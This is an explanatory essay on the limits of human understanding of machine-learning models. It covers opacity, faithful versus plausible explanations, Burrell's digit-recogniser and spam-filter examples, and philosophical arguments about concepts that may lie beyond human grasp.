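# Can people understand how machines reason? The limits of human concepts in explaining what algorithms produce

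## How a learned model produces a result, and what would count as explaining it

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. To build a program that approves loans or filters spam, developers collect past cases and run a training procedure that finds a formula to fit them, rather than writing the rules themselves. This formula, called the model, may contain a few dozen adjustable numbers or many billions. With the largest models, such as those behind chatbots, even the developers often cannot say how or why a given input led to a given output, a condition known as opacity. The field that tries to reduce opacity is called interpretability or explainability, terms that many writers use interchangeably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, reports that researchers cannot yet reliably explain why AI systems produce particular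 outputs.

Better tools may close some of that gap, but part of it may come from human limits. People explain a decision by naming factors that mean something to them, such as income, intent or genre, and training does not require the numbers inside a model to correspond to any such factor. Where they don't, people seeking an explanation may lack the concepts or mental capacity to understand it, or the imagination to look in the right place.

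### Weights, activations and features

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes on the sum, usually after a simple extra step such as replacing negative sums with zero. The number a unit passes on is called its activation. The network's inputs, called input features, are measured properties of the data, such as an applicant's income, a pixel's brightness or the presence of a word in an email. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

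Suppose a lender's model contains a hidden unit with a weight of 0.8 on income, −0.5 on debt and 0.3 on a postcode code. Income and debt are on a rescaled range, and the code is 1 for one group of postcodes and 0 for all others. For an applicant with income 1.0, debt 0.6 and code 1, the unit computes

0.8 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8

The sum is positive, so the extra step leaves it unchanged and the activation is 0.8. It is hard to say what this number measures, because it combines income, debt and address in proportions that nobody chose, and the mixture has no everyday name. Calling it "creditworthiness" would be a guess at its purpose, not a description of what it contains. An applicant with the same income, no debt and a postcode outside the group also scores 0.8, so this unit's output alone does not allow later layers to distinguish the two applicants.

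Training sets the weights, which usually start out random. The procedure runs the model on a past case, compares the output with what happened, and works out which way a small change in each weight would reduce the error. It then nudges each weight in that direction and repeats, often millions of times. As an example of one step, suppose the unit's activation is the whole model's prediction and the applicant repaid, which the data record as 1. The error is 0.2, and its square is 0.04. The slope of the squared error with respect to each weight is −2 × 0.2 × that weight's input, which gives −0.4 for income, −0.24 for debt and −0.4 for the postcode. Moving each weight against its slope by a tenth of that amount gives new weights of 0.84, −0.476 and 0.34. The same applicant now scores about 0.89, and the squared error drops to about 0.01.

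The postcode weight went up because the code happened to be 1 for somebody who repaid. The arithmetic would have been identical if that column had recorded shoe size. Later cases may push the weight back down, and training keeps whatever combination of numbers predicts well, whether or not it has a name. People specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks.

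Real networks have thousands of units in a layer, and single units are hard to name because one unit often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Researchers therefore tend to look for internal features, which are patterns of activations that function as a whole in the network, whether or not people have a name for them. In the simplest picture, the strength of an internal feature is a weighted sum of unit activations, with fixed weights. If two hidden units have activations of 0.8 and 0.2, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the strength is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64. Many internal features can share the same units, and a layer may hold more internal features than it has units. Barez and colleagues treat both ideas as hypotheses. The weighted-sum picture works well in some settings but has known counterexamples.

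A machine concept is a distinction that a model represents and uses. It may match a human concept, such as "dog" or "the colour red". The survey defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that recurs across contexts, so a machine concept need not have a natural human description.

### What an explanation has to do

A semantic explanation accounts for a result in terms of factors that mean something to people, such as "the email asks for money". By that standard, a printout of all the model's weights explains nothing, even though the weights determine the output for every input. The explanation must also suit human-scale reasoning, using only as many factors and steps as a person can hold in mind at once.

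An explanation should also be true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately represent the process behind the prediction. (NLP is natural language processing, the handling of text by computers.) To illustrate the difference, they imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. The highlights would help users spot wrong answers, but they would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

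Neither a user's satisfaction nor a user's success is evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable, since an explanation simplifies the model, loses information, and will therefore fail to match it for some inputs. They propose a scale instead, on which an explanation can be faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats their distinction and adds that, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, researchers test faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

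Of the four common forms of explanation, a list of weighted factors is probably the most familiar. For the lender's hidden unit, the list would be income +0.8, postcode +0.3 and debt −0.3. This list is complete for one unit on its own. But in a deep network, the effect of one input often depends on the others, and giving each input its own share assumes that the contributions are independent. Such a list also leaves out what the network does between the first layer and the last, and different methods can produce substantially different lists for the same prediction.

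A simpler stand-in model is a short set of rules, or a small decision tree, that copies the large model's outputs as closely as possible. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which the two agree. High fidelity helps a person predict the large model's outputs. It is weaker evidence about how the large model works, because two models can produce identical outputs in different ways, such as one using robust patterns in the data and the other using a brittle shortcut.

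A counterfactual states what would have had to be different for the result to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions, because they judged the legal duties to explain such decisions to be weak. Their example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. Everything else stays fixed, and ideally the change is as small as possible. If the lender in the earlier example requires a score of 0.9, it could truthfully tell the applicant who scored 0.8 that a debt of 0.4 instead of 0.6 would have been enough, or that an income of 1.125 instead of 1.0 would have been. Neither explanation mentions the postcode, which added as much to the score as the debt took away. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this sort of limit.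 A counterfactual describes how the decision depends on outside facts but does not describe the internal logic, and they value it mainly because it helps a person to act.

An account of the internal calculation is meant to identify which features a network computes from the input and how these combine into the output. A pattern inside the network can accompany an output without causing it, so researchers support these accounts with interventions, in which they deliberately change an internal state to see whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues regard this form of explanation as supporting the strongest claims. It also takes the most work, and it is often incomplete, since finding one causal pathway does not rule out others that produce the same output.

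### Three ways a semantic explanation can fail

A factor can affect a model's output even though people have no concept for it. The closest everyday experience is meeting a foreign word with no counterpart in one's own language. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) mentions the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warmth and cosiness in company, and the Korean *jeong*, an affection that grows only with time. An English speaker can learn either word from a paragraph of description and some examples, but that might not be enough to learn a machine concept.

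Hewitt and colleagues assume, without trying to prove it, that humans and machines divide up the world differently, and they propose coining new words for machine concepts. They concede that any concept might be described at greater length in existing words, but ask the reader to imagine describing a house every time instead of using the word "house". If every machine concept can be described in ordinary words, however many it takes, then a missing concept is partly a problem of length. Little is known about how many machine concepts are hard to describe in ordinary words, and Barez and colleagues call the study of them underexplored.

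In the case of too many parts, each factor has a familiar name, and the only difficulty is that there are more factors than a person can combine. Every line of a tax return, for example, refers to something ordinary (wages, mortgage interest, the age of a child), yet few people could say from memory how the total would change if three lines changed at once. Ten yes-or-no factors can distinguish 1,024 kinds of applicant, and thirty can distinguish more than a billion.

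Selbst and Barocas (2018), in the law review article *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot practically inspect them. Their minimum test of understanding is whether a person can work out in their head what output the model gives for a given input. Having many variables can make this difficult, but so can the shape of a relationship. A straight-line relationship is easy to extend to new cases, while one that rises and then falls, or jumps at some threshold, can be hard to work with even when there are very few variables. Selbst and Barocas mention features with no equivalent in human thought but set them aside, because the lending models they have in mind mostly use factors that experts picked by hand, such as length of employment. That reason does not apply to a network that forms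 its own internal features from pixels or text.

An unexpected factor is easy to state once found, but nobody would have thought to look for it. In 2002 an executive at the retailer Canadian Tire compared what holders of its credit card bought with how they paid their debts. The journalist Charles Duhigg told Vigeland (2009), in *How credit card companies track you*, that buyers of premium wild birdseed very rarely defaulted, while buyers of chrome car accessories defaulted more often. CJR's *the psychology of collections*, a magazine commentary on Duhigg's reporting, lists buying felt pads that stop chair legs from scratching the floor as another sign of a reliable payer.

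The finding that people who buy birdseed tend to pay their bills uses familiar concepts and is easy to remember. It also seemed easy to explain afterwards, on the theory that people who spend money on birds they do not own feel a sense of moral obligation, which makes them pay. That may be true, but the correlation would look the same if birdseed buyers were simply older or better off, so an explanation that comes this easily deserves some suspicion. Other relationships have no obvious explanation. Selbst and Barocas reserve the word "nonintuitive" for these, and quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm on marketers who will choose which shoes to advertise to a person based on the fruit that person eats for breakfast.

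The three failures need different remedies. When people lack a concept, they can be taught it with a new name and enough examples to learn the distinction. When a rule has too many parts, new names help little unless they group parts together, and it is more useful to simplify the rule or have software combine the parts. Finding an unexpected factor requires a search that does not start from human guesses. Researchers must then find out separately why the relationship holds, because no description of the rule will explain that. Evidence about the limits of human understanding should be sorted by the same three failures. People who overlook a cue in an experiment might still understand it once they see it, and people who lose track of forty named factors do not necessarily lack any of the concepts involved.

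### Secrecy and lack of training

Secrecy and a lack of technical training are more ordinary obstacles that can look the same from outside. A lender may hide that it scores applicants, or admit to the score but withhold the formula, either as a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming it. Disclosure would solve this problem, which also arose when a bank manager gave no reasons for a decision. Source code means little to a reader who cannot program, but a course or a hired expert would help. Selbst and Barocas, who build on Jenna Burrell's three forms of opacity, point out that neither obstacle is unique to machine learning.

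A fair test of the limits of human concepts therefore has to assume a trained specialist with access to the weights, the training data and every activation. If the specialist still cannot say why the model produced its result, the cause may be a missing concept, too many parts to follow or a factor nobody expected. It may also be that nobody has built the right tool yet, which is hard to rule out.

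## Burrell's argument from two small classifiers

In *How the machine ‘thinks’* (*Big Data & Society*, 2016), Burrell argued that even a specialist with full access to a learned model may be unable to understand it. She separated three forms of opacity. Two of them, secrecy and technical illiteracy, are the ordinary obstacles described above. The third comes from a mismatch between training, which optimises a formula over a great many dimensions at once, and people, who reason on a human scale and interpret things by what they mean. A dimension here is one quantity that the model takes into account, so a filter that checks an email for 1,899 words works in 1,899 dimensions.

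Each form of opacity calls for its own remedy, a point that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, adopts from Burrell. The mismatch is harder to fix than secrecy or illiteracy. In *What's happening inside the black box* (2016), a blog post on Burrell's article, the philosopher John Danaher concluded that neither new laws nor public education would remove it, and that the only solution was to redesign the system. According to *Reading Group Summary* (2019), notes from a university workshop on algorithms, Burrell herself recommends a mild form of redesign, which is to keep only the features that matter most to the classification. She also recommends audits.

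Large commercial systems are hard to understand partly because teams of programmers build them out of older code and the data may run to billions of examples. Burrell's two worked cases have none of these complications, so they are a good test of whether the mismatch exists on its own.

### A digit recogniser with no bars or ovals

One classifier is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits in 8-by-8-pixel images. Each of its 25 hidden units has a weight for each of the 64 pixels, which makes 1,600 weights before the output layer. A researcher can therefore display a unit's weights as an image that shows where ink raises the unit's activation and where it lowers it.

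A person might describe an 8 as two closed loops and a 7 as a bar with a slanting stroke. None of the 25 pictures shows a bar or an oval, though some should if the network divided the task that way. The pictures also differ between two training runs on the same data.

Runs differ because training starts from random weights. *Neural Networks Learning* (2018), a programmer's write-up of a similar exercise with 25 hidden units and larger images, starts every weight at a random value between −0.12 and 0.12. Hidden units that started out identical would receive identical adjustments at every step and remain copies of each other. From different starting points, training can reach different sets of weights that fit the data about equally well. Part of the difference may also be just the order of the hidden units, since shuffling the 25 units, along with their connections to the output, doesn't change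 any of the network's answers.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports that Søgaard has since given the two puzzles separate names, training-opacity (why the weights took the values they did) and inference-opacity (why the network gives a certain output for a certain input). The disagreement between runs is a case of training-opacity. It doesn't necessarily prevent people from explaining how one finished network classified one image, just as two students can solve a problem by different methods and each method can still be clear. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that progress on training-opacity would most likely help with inference-opacity, since the finished network is a direct product of its training.

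The missing bars and ovals are more directly relevant to human concepts, and Burrell's network is not the only one that lacks such features. The mathematics education site 3Blue1Brown trained a digit recogniser with two hidden layers of 16 units and 13,002 adjustable numbers, and it classified about 96% of new images correctly. *Analyzing our neural network* describes the hope that the first hidden layer would pick out short edges, but its weights looked "almost random", with some loose blobs. The network also classified an image of pure noise as a 5 with high confidence.

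Messy weights are weak evidence of an alien concept, though. Under the training arithmetic described earlier, the slope for a weight is proportional to its input. A corner pixel that is blank in every training image has an input of zero, so the error never changes its weight, which may keep its random starting value. *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, a page in the documentation of the widely used programming library scikit-learn, gives unused weights as one possible reason for an unstructured picture. Some of what looks inscrutable in such a picture may be leftover noise that doesn't affect any decision.

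The result also depends on the type of network and on how people examine it. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) examined digit recognisers with a modified hidden layer, which multiplies pairs of weighted sums instead of replacing negative sums with zero. The score for each digit then depends on products of pairs of pixels. Standard algebra can break the table of weights for these pairs into pixel patterns called eigenvectors and rank them by importance. A person can read the top patterns well enough for most purposes. They emphasise a curve segment specific to the digit or resemble a typical image of it, and two of the leading patterns for the digit 5 detect its bottom segment. In networks trained without precautions against overfitting, the patterns focused on outlying pixels. Adding random noise to the training images made the patterns easier to interpret.

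So a network can learn to recognise digits with parts that look much like strokes. This weakens the inference from "these weights show no bars or ovals" to "people have no concept for what this network computes". It does not show what Burrell's 25 units were doing, because the method, as *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) acknowledges, works only for networks of the modified type.

To show that people lack a concept for what a unit responds to, a researcher would have to find out what that is, change the unit's activation to check that it matters, and then be unable to describe what it responds to, even at length. Looking at the weights is a much weaker test. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) holds that features can look inscrutable or gerrymandered even to a person who knows what they track and what each unit contributes. The digit recogniser may be an example,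 but nobody can tell from the pictures alone.

### A spam filter that adds up words

The other case is a spam filter from *Programming Exercise 6*, a handout for Andrew Ng's online course on machine learning. Students first put the email in lower case, replace each web address with the same placeholder, and cut words to their stems, so that "discounts" and "discounting" both become "discount". They then go through a list of 1,899 common words and record a 1 for each word that occurs in the email and a 0 for each that does not.

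Programmers call this a bag of words because it ignores word order. "I owe you, not her" and "You owe her, not I" produce the same 1s and 0s. It also ignores repetition, so a word that occurs five times is still recorded as 1.

The spam filter is a support vector machine trained on 4,000 emails. Training gives each word a weight, chosen to leave as wide a gap as possible between spam and other emails. To classify a new email, the filter adds the weights of the words in it to a fixed starting number and marks the email as spam if the total is above zero. It correctly classifies about 98.5% of 1,000 emails held back from training.

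Burrell lists some of the weights she obtained, including 0.500810 for "our", 0.464474 for "click" and −0.001861 for "Nigeria". The weight for "Nigeria" is striking because many people's idea of a typical spam email is the Nigerian scam, in which a stranger promises a share of a fortune and asks for help or money. Someone explaining why such an email is spam would describe that story. The filter has no weight for the story, and the word "Nigeria" has almost no effect, counting very slightly against classifying the email as spam.

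A word can be more common in spam than in honest mail and still have a weight near zero. A support vector machine adjusts its weights mainly for emails that are close to the dividing line or on the wrong side of it. If other words already put the Nigerian scams well over the line, training need not raise the weight of "Nigeria". The weight describes what the word adds to all the other words, which is not what a person means by calling it a sign of spam.

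She then tested the filter, which correctly marked a scam email as spam and passed an email from a friend. Without "please" and the mention of money, the scam email passed too. A person would still recognise the edited scam by its plot, and would be unlikely to treat politeness as a sign of a scam.

The blog post *Spam Classification* (2018) gives weights from another run of the exercise. "Please" has a weight of 0.261 and "dollar" has 0.324, so deleting both from an email lowers its total by about 0.58, roughly three hundred times the effect of deleting "Nigeria" in Burrell's version.

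Users of working filters had been surprised in the same way much earlier. *Nigerian mystery* (Meyer, 2003), a message to the developers of the SpamBayes filter, quotes a user whose newly installed copy had let a Nigerian scam through. The user expected "Nigeria", "petroleum" and "million" to be among the clues that the program listed for the email, but none of them was, although "million" occurred five times. Training on too few emails could also explain why these words were missing, so the episode is better evidence about what people expect than about what filters learn.

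A short invented email shows how the sum works:

"Click here for our Nigeria photos and tell me which ones you like best."

Three of Burrell's weights apply to it:

0.500810 + 0.464474 − 0.001861 = 0.963423

The rest of the numbers are made up for the example. Suppose that the fixed starting number is −0.55, and that each of the other eleven words has a weight of −0.04. The total is then

0.963423 − 0.55 − 11 × 0.04 = −0.026577

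which is just below zero, so the email gets through. None of the eleven words has even a tenth of the weight of "our", but together they outweigh what is left of the case for spam. Deleting any one of them brings the total to 0.013423 and turns the email into spam. There are therefore eleven true counterfactual explanations of the form "without the word 'best', this would have been spam", and each of them gives a single word credit for something that all eleven did. Deleting "Nigeria" changes nothing.

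Real emails involve more terms than this. The handout's sample email, a short reply about the cost of hosting a website, contains 45 of the 1,899 words.

### Many parts, but few missing concepts

Nearly everything in the spam filter is an ordinary word with a numerical weight. Anyone who can add could use the list of weights to score an email by hand and reach the filter's answer through the same calculation. This account is completely faithful, but it has too many parts to hold in mind and can't be reduced to a sentence such as "the email asks for money". The case therefore shows a failure of human-scale reasoning, but it doesn't support the idea that people lack the concepts.

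It also contains a few unexpected factors. Hardly anybody asked to list the signs of spam would begin with "our", though it makes some sense in hindsight, since businesses write about "our products" and "our offer". The top fifteen words in *Spam Classification* include "nbsp", the web page code for a space, probably because advertisers were more likely than friends to send emails formatted like web pages.

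The spam filter is also more stable than the digit recogniser. The 2018 run produced weights of 0.500614 for "our" and 0.465916 for "click", almost the same as Burrell's. This kind of filter has a single best set of weights for given data and settings, so careful training runs end up close to it. A network with hidden units, like the digit recogniser, has many good solutions. The two classifiers therefore differ in the respects that matter for Burrell's argument, since only the spam filter has named parts and a repeatable result.

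*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice when competent people cannot examine it because it has too many connections and weights, and opaque in principle when nobody is in a position to understand it at all. On the paper's account, learned models will often be opaque in principle because they set part of their own programming without human oversight. The spam filter is a counterexample, because training set all of its word weights without oversight and people can still read them. If opacity in principle exists, it must come from something more than learning from data, and hidden units with no names are the obvious candidate.

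Another objection is that the filter could not use meaning, because its designers discarded word order before training, and with it most of what makes an email a scam. The gap between the filter's sum and a human account of the email therefore comes partly from how people prepared the data. Modern language models process words in order, and their internal features can reflect what a passage is about.

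A language model may well compute something close to "a stranger is asking for money", which would bring its grounds nearer to a human explanation than anything in the bag-of-words filter, whose factors have names but little meaning. But the model must form that feature internally, and it comes with no list of what each feature means. Burrell's case therefore does not carry over directly to current systems, either as a reason to worry that people can't understand them or as reassurance that they can.

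### The reply that people are opaque too

Burrell concedes that human judgement is opaque in the digit case too. People recognise a handwritten 5 at a glance and cannot say how they do it. Bars and ovals describe the digit, but they may have little to do with what happens in a reader's brain.

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019) built a general reply on this kind of observation in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because the critics overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Much human decision-making has its own transparency problems, and they argue that in some respects AI does little worse or even better.

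Much of the support for this view comes from psychology. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Participants were sometimes unaware of something that had influenced their response, or were aware of it but not of its influence. When asked for their reasons, they tended to give what would plausibly have caused such a response, so their explanations were plausible but not faithful, in the terms used earlier.

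That evidence is contested. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon defended some uses of verbal reports against Nisbett and Wilson. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats their dispute as typical of how polarised views on introspection had become. Other critics reanalysed one of the studies behind the pessimistic view and found that people did have access to their mental processes. They thought it more productive to ask under what conditions people have such access.

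Hill opposes the reply in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* and reduces it to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. The worry may be justified even if the first premise is true. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet the higher one. Some reasons for being stricter with machines are fairly obvious. One model may decide millions of cases, so a single hidden fault is repeated across them. Developers can also choose a more readable design for a model, which is not possible with a human judge.

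People's actual reason for applying a double standard may be less respectable. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, summarises research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people wrongly believe they understand how others decide. Some officials make the opposite mistake. The blog post *Humans as blackboxes, machines as transparent* (2019) quotes a passage of *Automating Inequality* in which Virginia Eubanks describes administrators who defended new welfare software by saying that nobody can know what goes on in a caseworker's head. She found it deeply troubling to treat people as unknowable and machines as transparent.

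Machines are easier to examine than people in one respect. *Reading Made-Up Minds*, a personal essay, points out that anyone with access to a model can give it the same case again with only the name changed, as often as they like, which is impossible with a human judge. Burrell's edited scam email is a test of this kind. It shows which words the result depends on, though a large model allows far more such tests than anyone could run or take in.

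The double-standard reply is mainly about what society should demand of algorithms. It does not refute the factual claim about human understanding, because a model is no easier to follow if people are hard to follow too. Its main contribution is to correct the human baseline. A person's explanation of why an email is a scam is easy to grasp, but it may not accurately describe how they spotted the scam. Still, when a bank manager gives a mistaken reason for refusing a loan, the applicant can understand and dispute it, which is much harder to do with a table of 1,899 weights.

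### Lists of top words

The natural way to shorten such a table is to print only the largest weights. *Programming Exercise 6* does this and tells students that an email is likely to count as spam if it contains words such as "guarantee", "remove", "dollar" and "price". Burrell warns that a list short enough for people to take in gives at best an incomplete understanding and at worst false reassurance. The filter let the invented email about the photos through, even though the two words in it with the largest weights, "our" and "click", both count towards spam.

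## Theoretical arguments that some machine concepts lie beyond people

Burrell's example of a digit recogniser does not settle whether the system contains anything that people have no concept for. In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers writing about animals, aliens and consciousness debated whether any concept could be beyond every human being. Researchers who study neural networks have recently taken up the question.

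### Bats, monkeys and electrons

Most bats perceive the world by sonar, using echoes to judge the distance, size, shape and texture of objects. Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, argued that people can form only a rough idea of what this is like for the bat. Imagining having webbed arms and poor eyesight only shows what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. The bat's experience still has some definite character, so Nagel concluded that people can know that some facts exist without being able to state them. He thought some facts might stay out of reach even if the human species lasted forever, because human minds lack the structure needed for the concepts involved.

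Nagel's examples are about experience, which a creature can understand only if it is similar enough to share the point of view. He saw no comparable obstacle to learning about a bat's brain. A Martian scientist without eyesight could understand lightning as a physical event, but never the human concept of lightning, which depends on how a flash looks. A neural network's activations are numbers that anyone with access can record, and arithmetic determines when they go up or down. In that respect a machine concept is more like lightning than like the experience of sonar. Nagel's argument about bats would apply to what it is like to be the model, if it is like anything, but not to what the model computes.

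The philosopher McGinn proposed a more general thesis in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but this doesn't make electrons less real. McGinn saw no guarantee that humans are free of such limits, and he argued that they are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness.

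A mind that cannot form a certain concept may still notice that it is missing something. McGinn imagines a creature whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could never form the idea of an atom, so it could never understand the physics that depends on atoms, but it might well see that there was something to explain.

If people were closed to a machine concept in this sense, researchers could observe it in a network, confirm that it affected the output, and still never learn what distinction it represented, even with new words, examples and years of training. This claim is much stronger than saying that nobody has named the concept yet, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would establish it. McGinn conceded that the long failure to explain consciousness is suggestive but hardly conclusive. Research on the inner workings of large networks is far younger than the philosophy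 of mind, so its failures are even weaker evidence of closure.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn conflates two meanings of "understanding" something, which are having a true theory of it and finding that theory intuitive. They argue that McGinn's evidence shows that people are baffled, not that they can't find the true theory. Their example is quantum superposition, in which a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever grasp this intuitively, but physicists can still describe the particle's behaviour accurately with equations. Ideas can also stop being baffling. People once thought it absurd that the earth moves or that solid objects are mostly empty space. And a theory can make perfect sense but be false, like Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy. Similarly, an explanation of a model can be plausible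 without being faithful to how the model reasons.

Their distinction allows for a partial understanding of machine concepts. Researchers might find a formula that predicts exactly when an internal feature is active and what follows from it, and so know a great deal about the model, but still lack a semantic explanation because they have no sense of what the feature is about.

### Calculations that nobody can follow

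Philosophers of science encountered a more practical version of the problem in computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every step that bears on whether to believe the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all those steps. Because opacity depends on who is trying to understand the process, one that is opaque to humans might be transparent to a faster mind.

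Humphreys argues that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. Scientists who rely on them have to understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities, a problem he calls the anthropocentric predicament.

The difficulty here is mostly the number of parts. A person could check any single addition or multiplication in a simulation or a neural network. But a language model that uses 100 billion weights performs roughly 100 billion multiplications for each word or piece of a word it produces. Someone who did one per second, day and night, would need more than 3,000 years to reproduce a single word.

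Whether this rules out an explanation depends on which steps the explanation has to include. Humphreys points out that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Likewise, a good explanation of why a simulation predicts a storm could be that a cold front is running into warm, damp air. It wouldn't need to list the multiplications.

People can have every detail of a computation and still lack the concepts to describe the patterns in it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise the water's temperature or turbulence in it. Physicists can look for temperature because they already have the concept. But Humphreys notes that some simulations produce new patterns, and scientists have to introduce new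 descriptions for them. The problem is likely to be worse with learned models, because scientists usually write a simulation's rules in terms they understand, such as pressure or population, but nobody writes a neural network's internal features.

Essential opacity may also not be permanent. Humphreys accepts that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require simulation, that step would no longer be opaque. A compact account of what a network computes, if one exists, would have a similar effect.

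### Arguments that nothing is out of reach

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues against the idea that a system of concepts could be completely alien to people. He associates having a set of concepts with having a language, so two creatures can have different conceptual schemes only if nobody can translate between their languages. He argues that a complete failure of translation makes no sense. An observer who treats a creature's noises as speech has to credit it with fairly specific beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without translating some of the speech. If nobody could translate any of it, there would be no reason to call the noises a language.

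An interpreter doesn't help. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how the English speakers would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. The Saturnians might tell them so, but the English speakers would then have to wonder whether they had understood the Saturnians correctly. Researchers would be in the same position if a language model wrote, in English, that one of its internal features has a meaning that English cannot express.

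Davidson's argument is persuasive when applied to a whole model. If nothing in a network corresponded to anything people recognise, people would have little reason to say that it contained concepts and not just numbers. But language models learn from human writing, and researchers have found many familiar concepts in them, so the remaining dispute is about whether individual concepts lie beyond people. Davidson treats such partial failures of translation more briefly. He thinks people can make sense of them by reference to what the two sides share, but that even then an interpreter need not attribute a disagreement to different concepts instead of different beliefs.

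Suppose an internal feature is active for pictures of dogs and also for a few foxes photographed on lawns. One researcher might say the network has an unnamed category covering both, while another might say it has the concept "dog" and mistakes these foxes for dogs. The activations are the same on either reading, so a machine concept that nearly matches a human one may not be a clear case of a concept that people lack.

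*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) disputes Davidson's step from languages to concepts. It uses his own work to construct counterexamples and argues that his argument rests on an equivocation. The step is also doubtful for neural networks, because researchers can identify an internal feature by measuring and changing activations, without interpreting any speech.

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Davidson and claims that people can understand anything that has an explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that people can make up for a lack of speed or memory with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. *David Deutsch's worldview*, a reader's notes on his ideas, gives his argument against limits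 that more speed or memory could not overcome. If people could not explain something, there would be an explanation of why they couldn't, and to deny this is to call the world inexplicable.

If Deutsch is right, people could acquire any machine concept, though it might take years of study and a lot of software. His argument is open to challenge from McGinn's view that there can be natural explanations that human minds cannot grasp. Deutsch could insist that nothing counts as an explanation unless people can understand it, but that would make his claim true by definition and uninformative about neural networks.

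Help with speed and memory also doesn't guarantee understanding. Someone who spent 3,000 years working through a language model's arithmetic would end up with the model's next word, but no reason for it. The claim also leaves open how long understanding would take. A concept that takes a specialist ten years to learn is of little use for checking a decision that a bank made this week.

### Overlapping sets of concepts

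The computer scientist Been Kim, one of the three researchers who proposed coining new words for machine concepts, pictures two overlapping circles, one for what people can represent and one for what machines can. Shared concepts such as "dog" are in the overlap. A human concept that a model never learned is only in the human circle, and a machine concept that people lack is only in the machine circle. People could never learn some of the concepts in the machine circle if McGinn's closure applied to them, but could learn all of them if Deutsch is right. Davidson's argument rules out the case in which people and machines share no concepts.

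The circles illustrate the question but are not evidence about it. Nobody knows how large the machine-only region is. It may be small if, as some researchers think, models tend to converge on the concepts people use.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, draw a different diagram. A large region contains everything a model represents and uses, and a smaller region inside it contains the part that people can interpret. The diagram leaves out human concepts that the model lacks. The part of the large region outside the smaller one contains xeno-representations, which they define as distinctions that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. An unexpected factor does not qualify, nor does a hostile goal that is easy to describe.

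Their main proposal is to separate locating an internal structure from interpreting it. Researchers can identify a structure by its coordinates, or by a procedure that finds it, then measure it and intervene on it before they know what it represents. Biologists do something similar with sperm whale calls, which have regular patterns of rhythm and tempo although much of their function is unknown.

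A candidate structure must meet three conditions. First, researchers can find it again across a defined range of contexts. Second, changing it affects what the model computes or does. Third, researchers using the available methods of interpretation can give only a weak or unstable account of its meaning, even though the structure itself is stable. Pierucci and colleagues would take a candidate more seriously if researchers also found it with independent methods, and if changing it had effects that random changes of the same size did not. They also want researchers to confirm the effects on fresh data, because searching enough structures and outcomes will turn up some striking coincidences.

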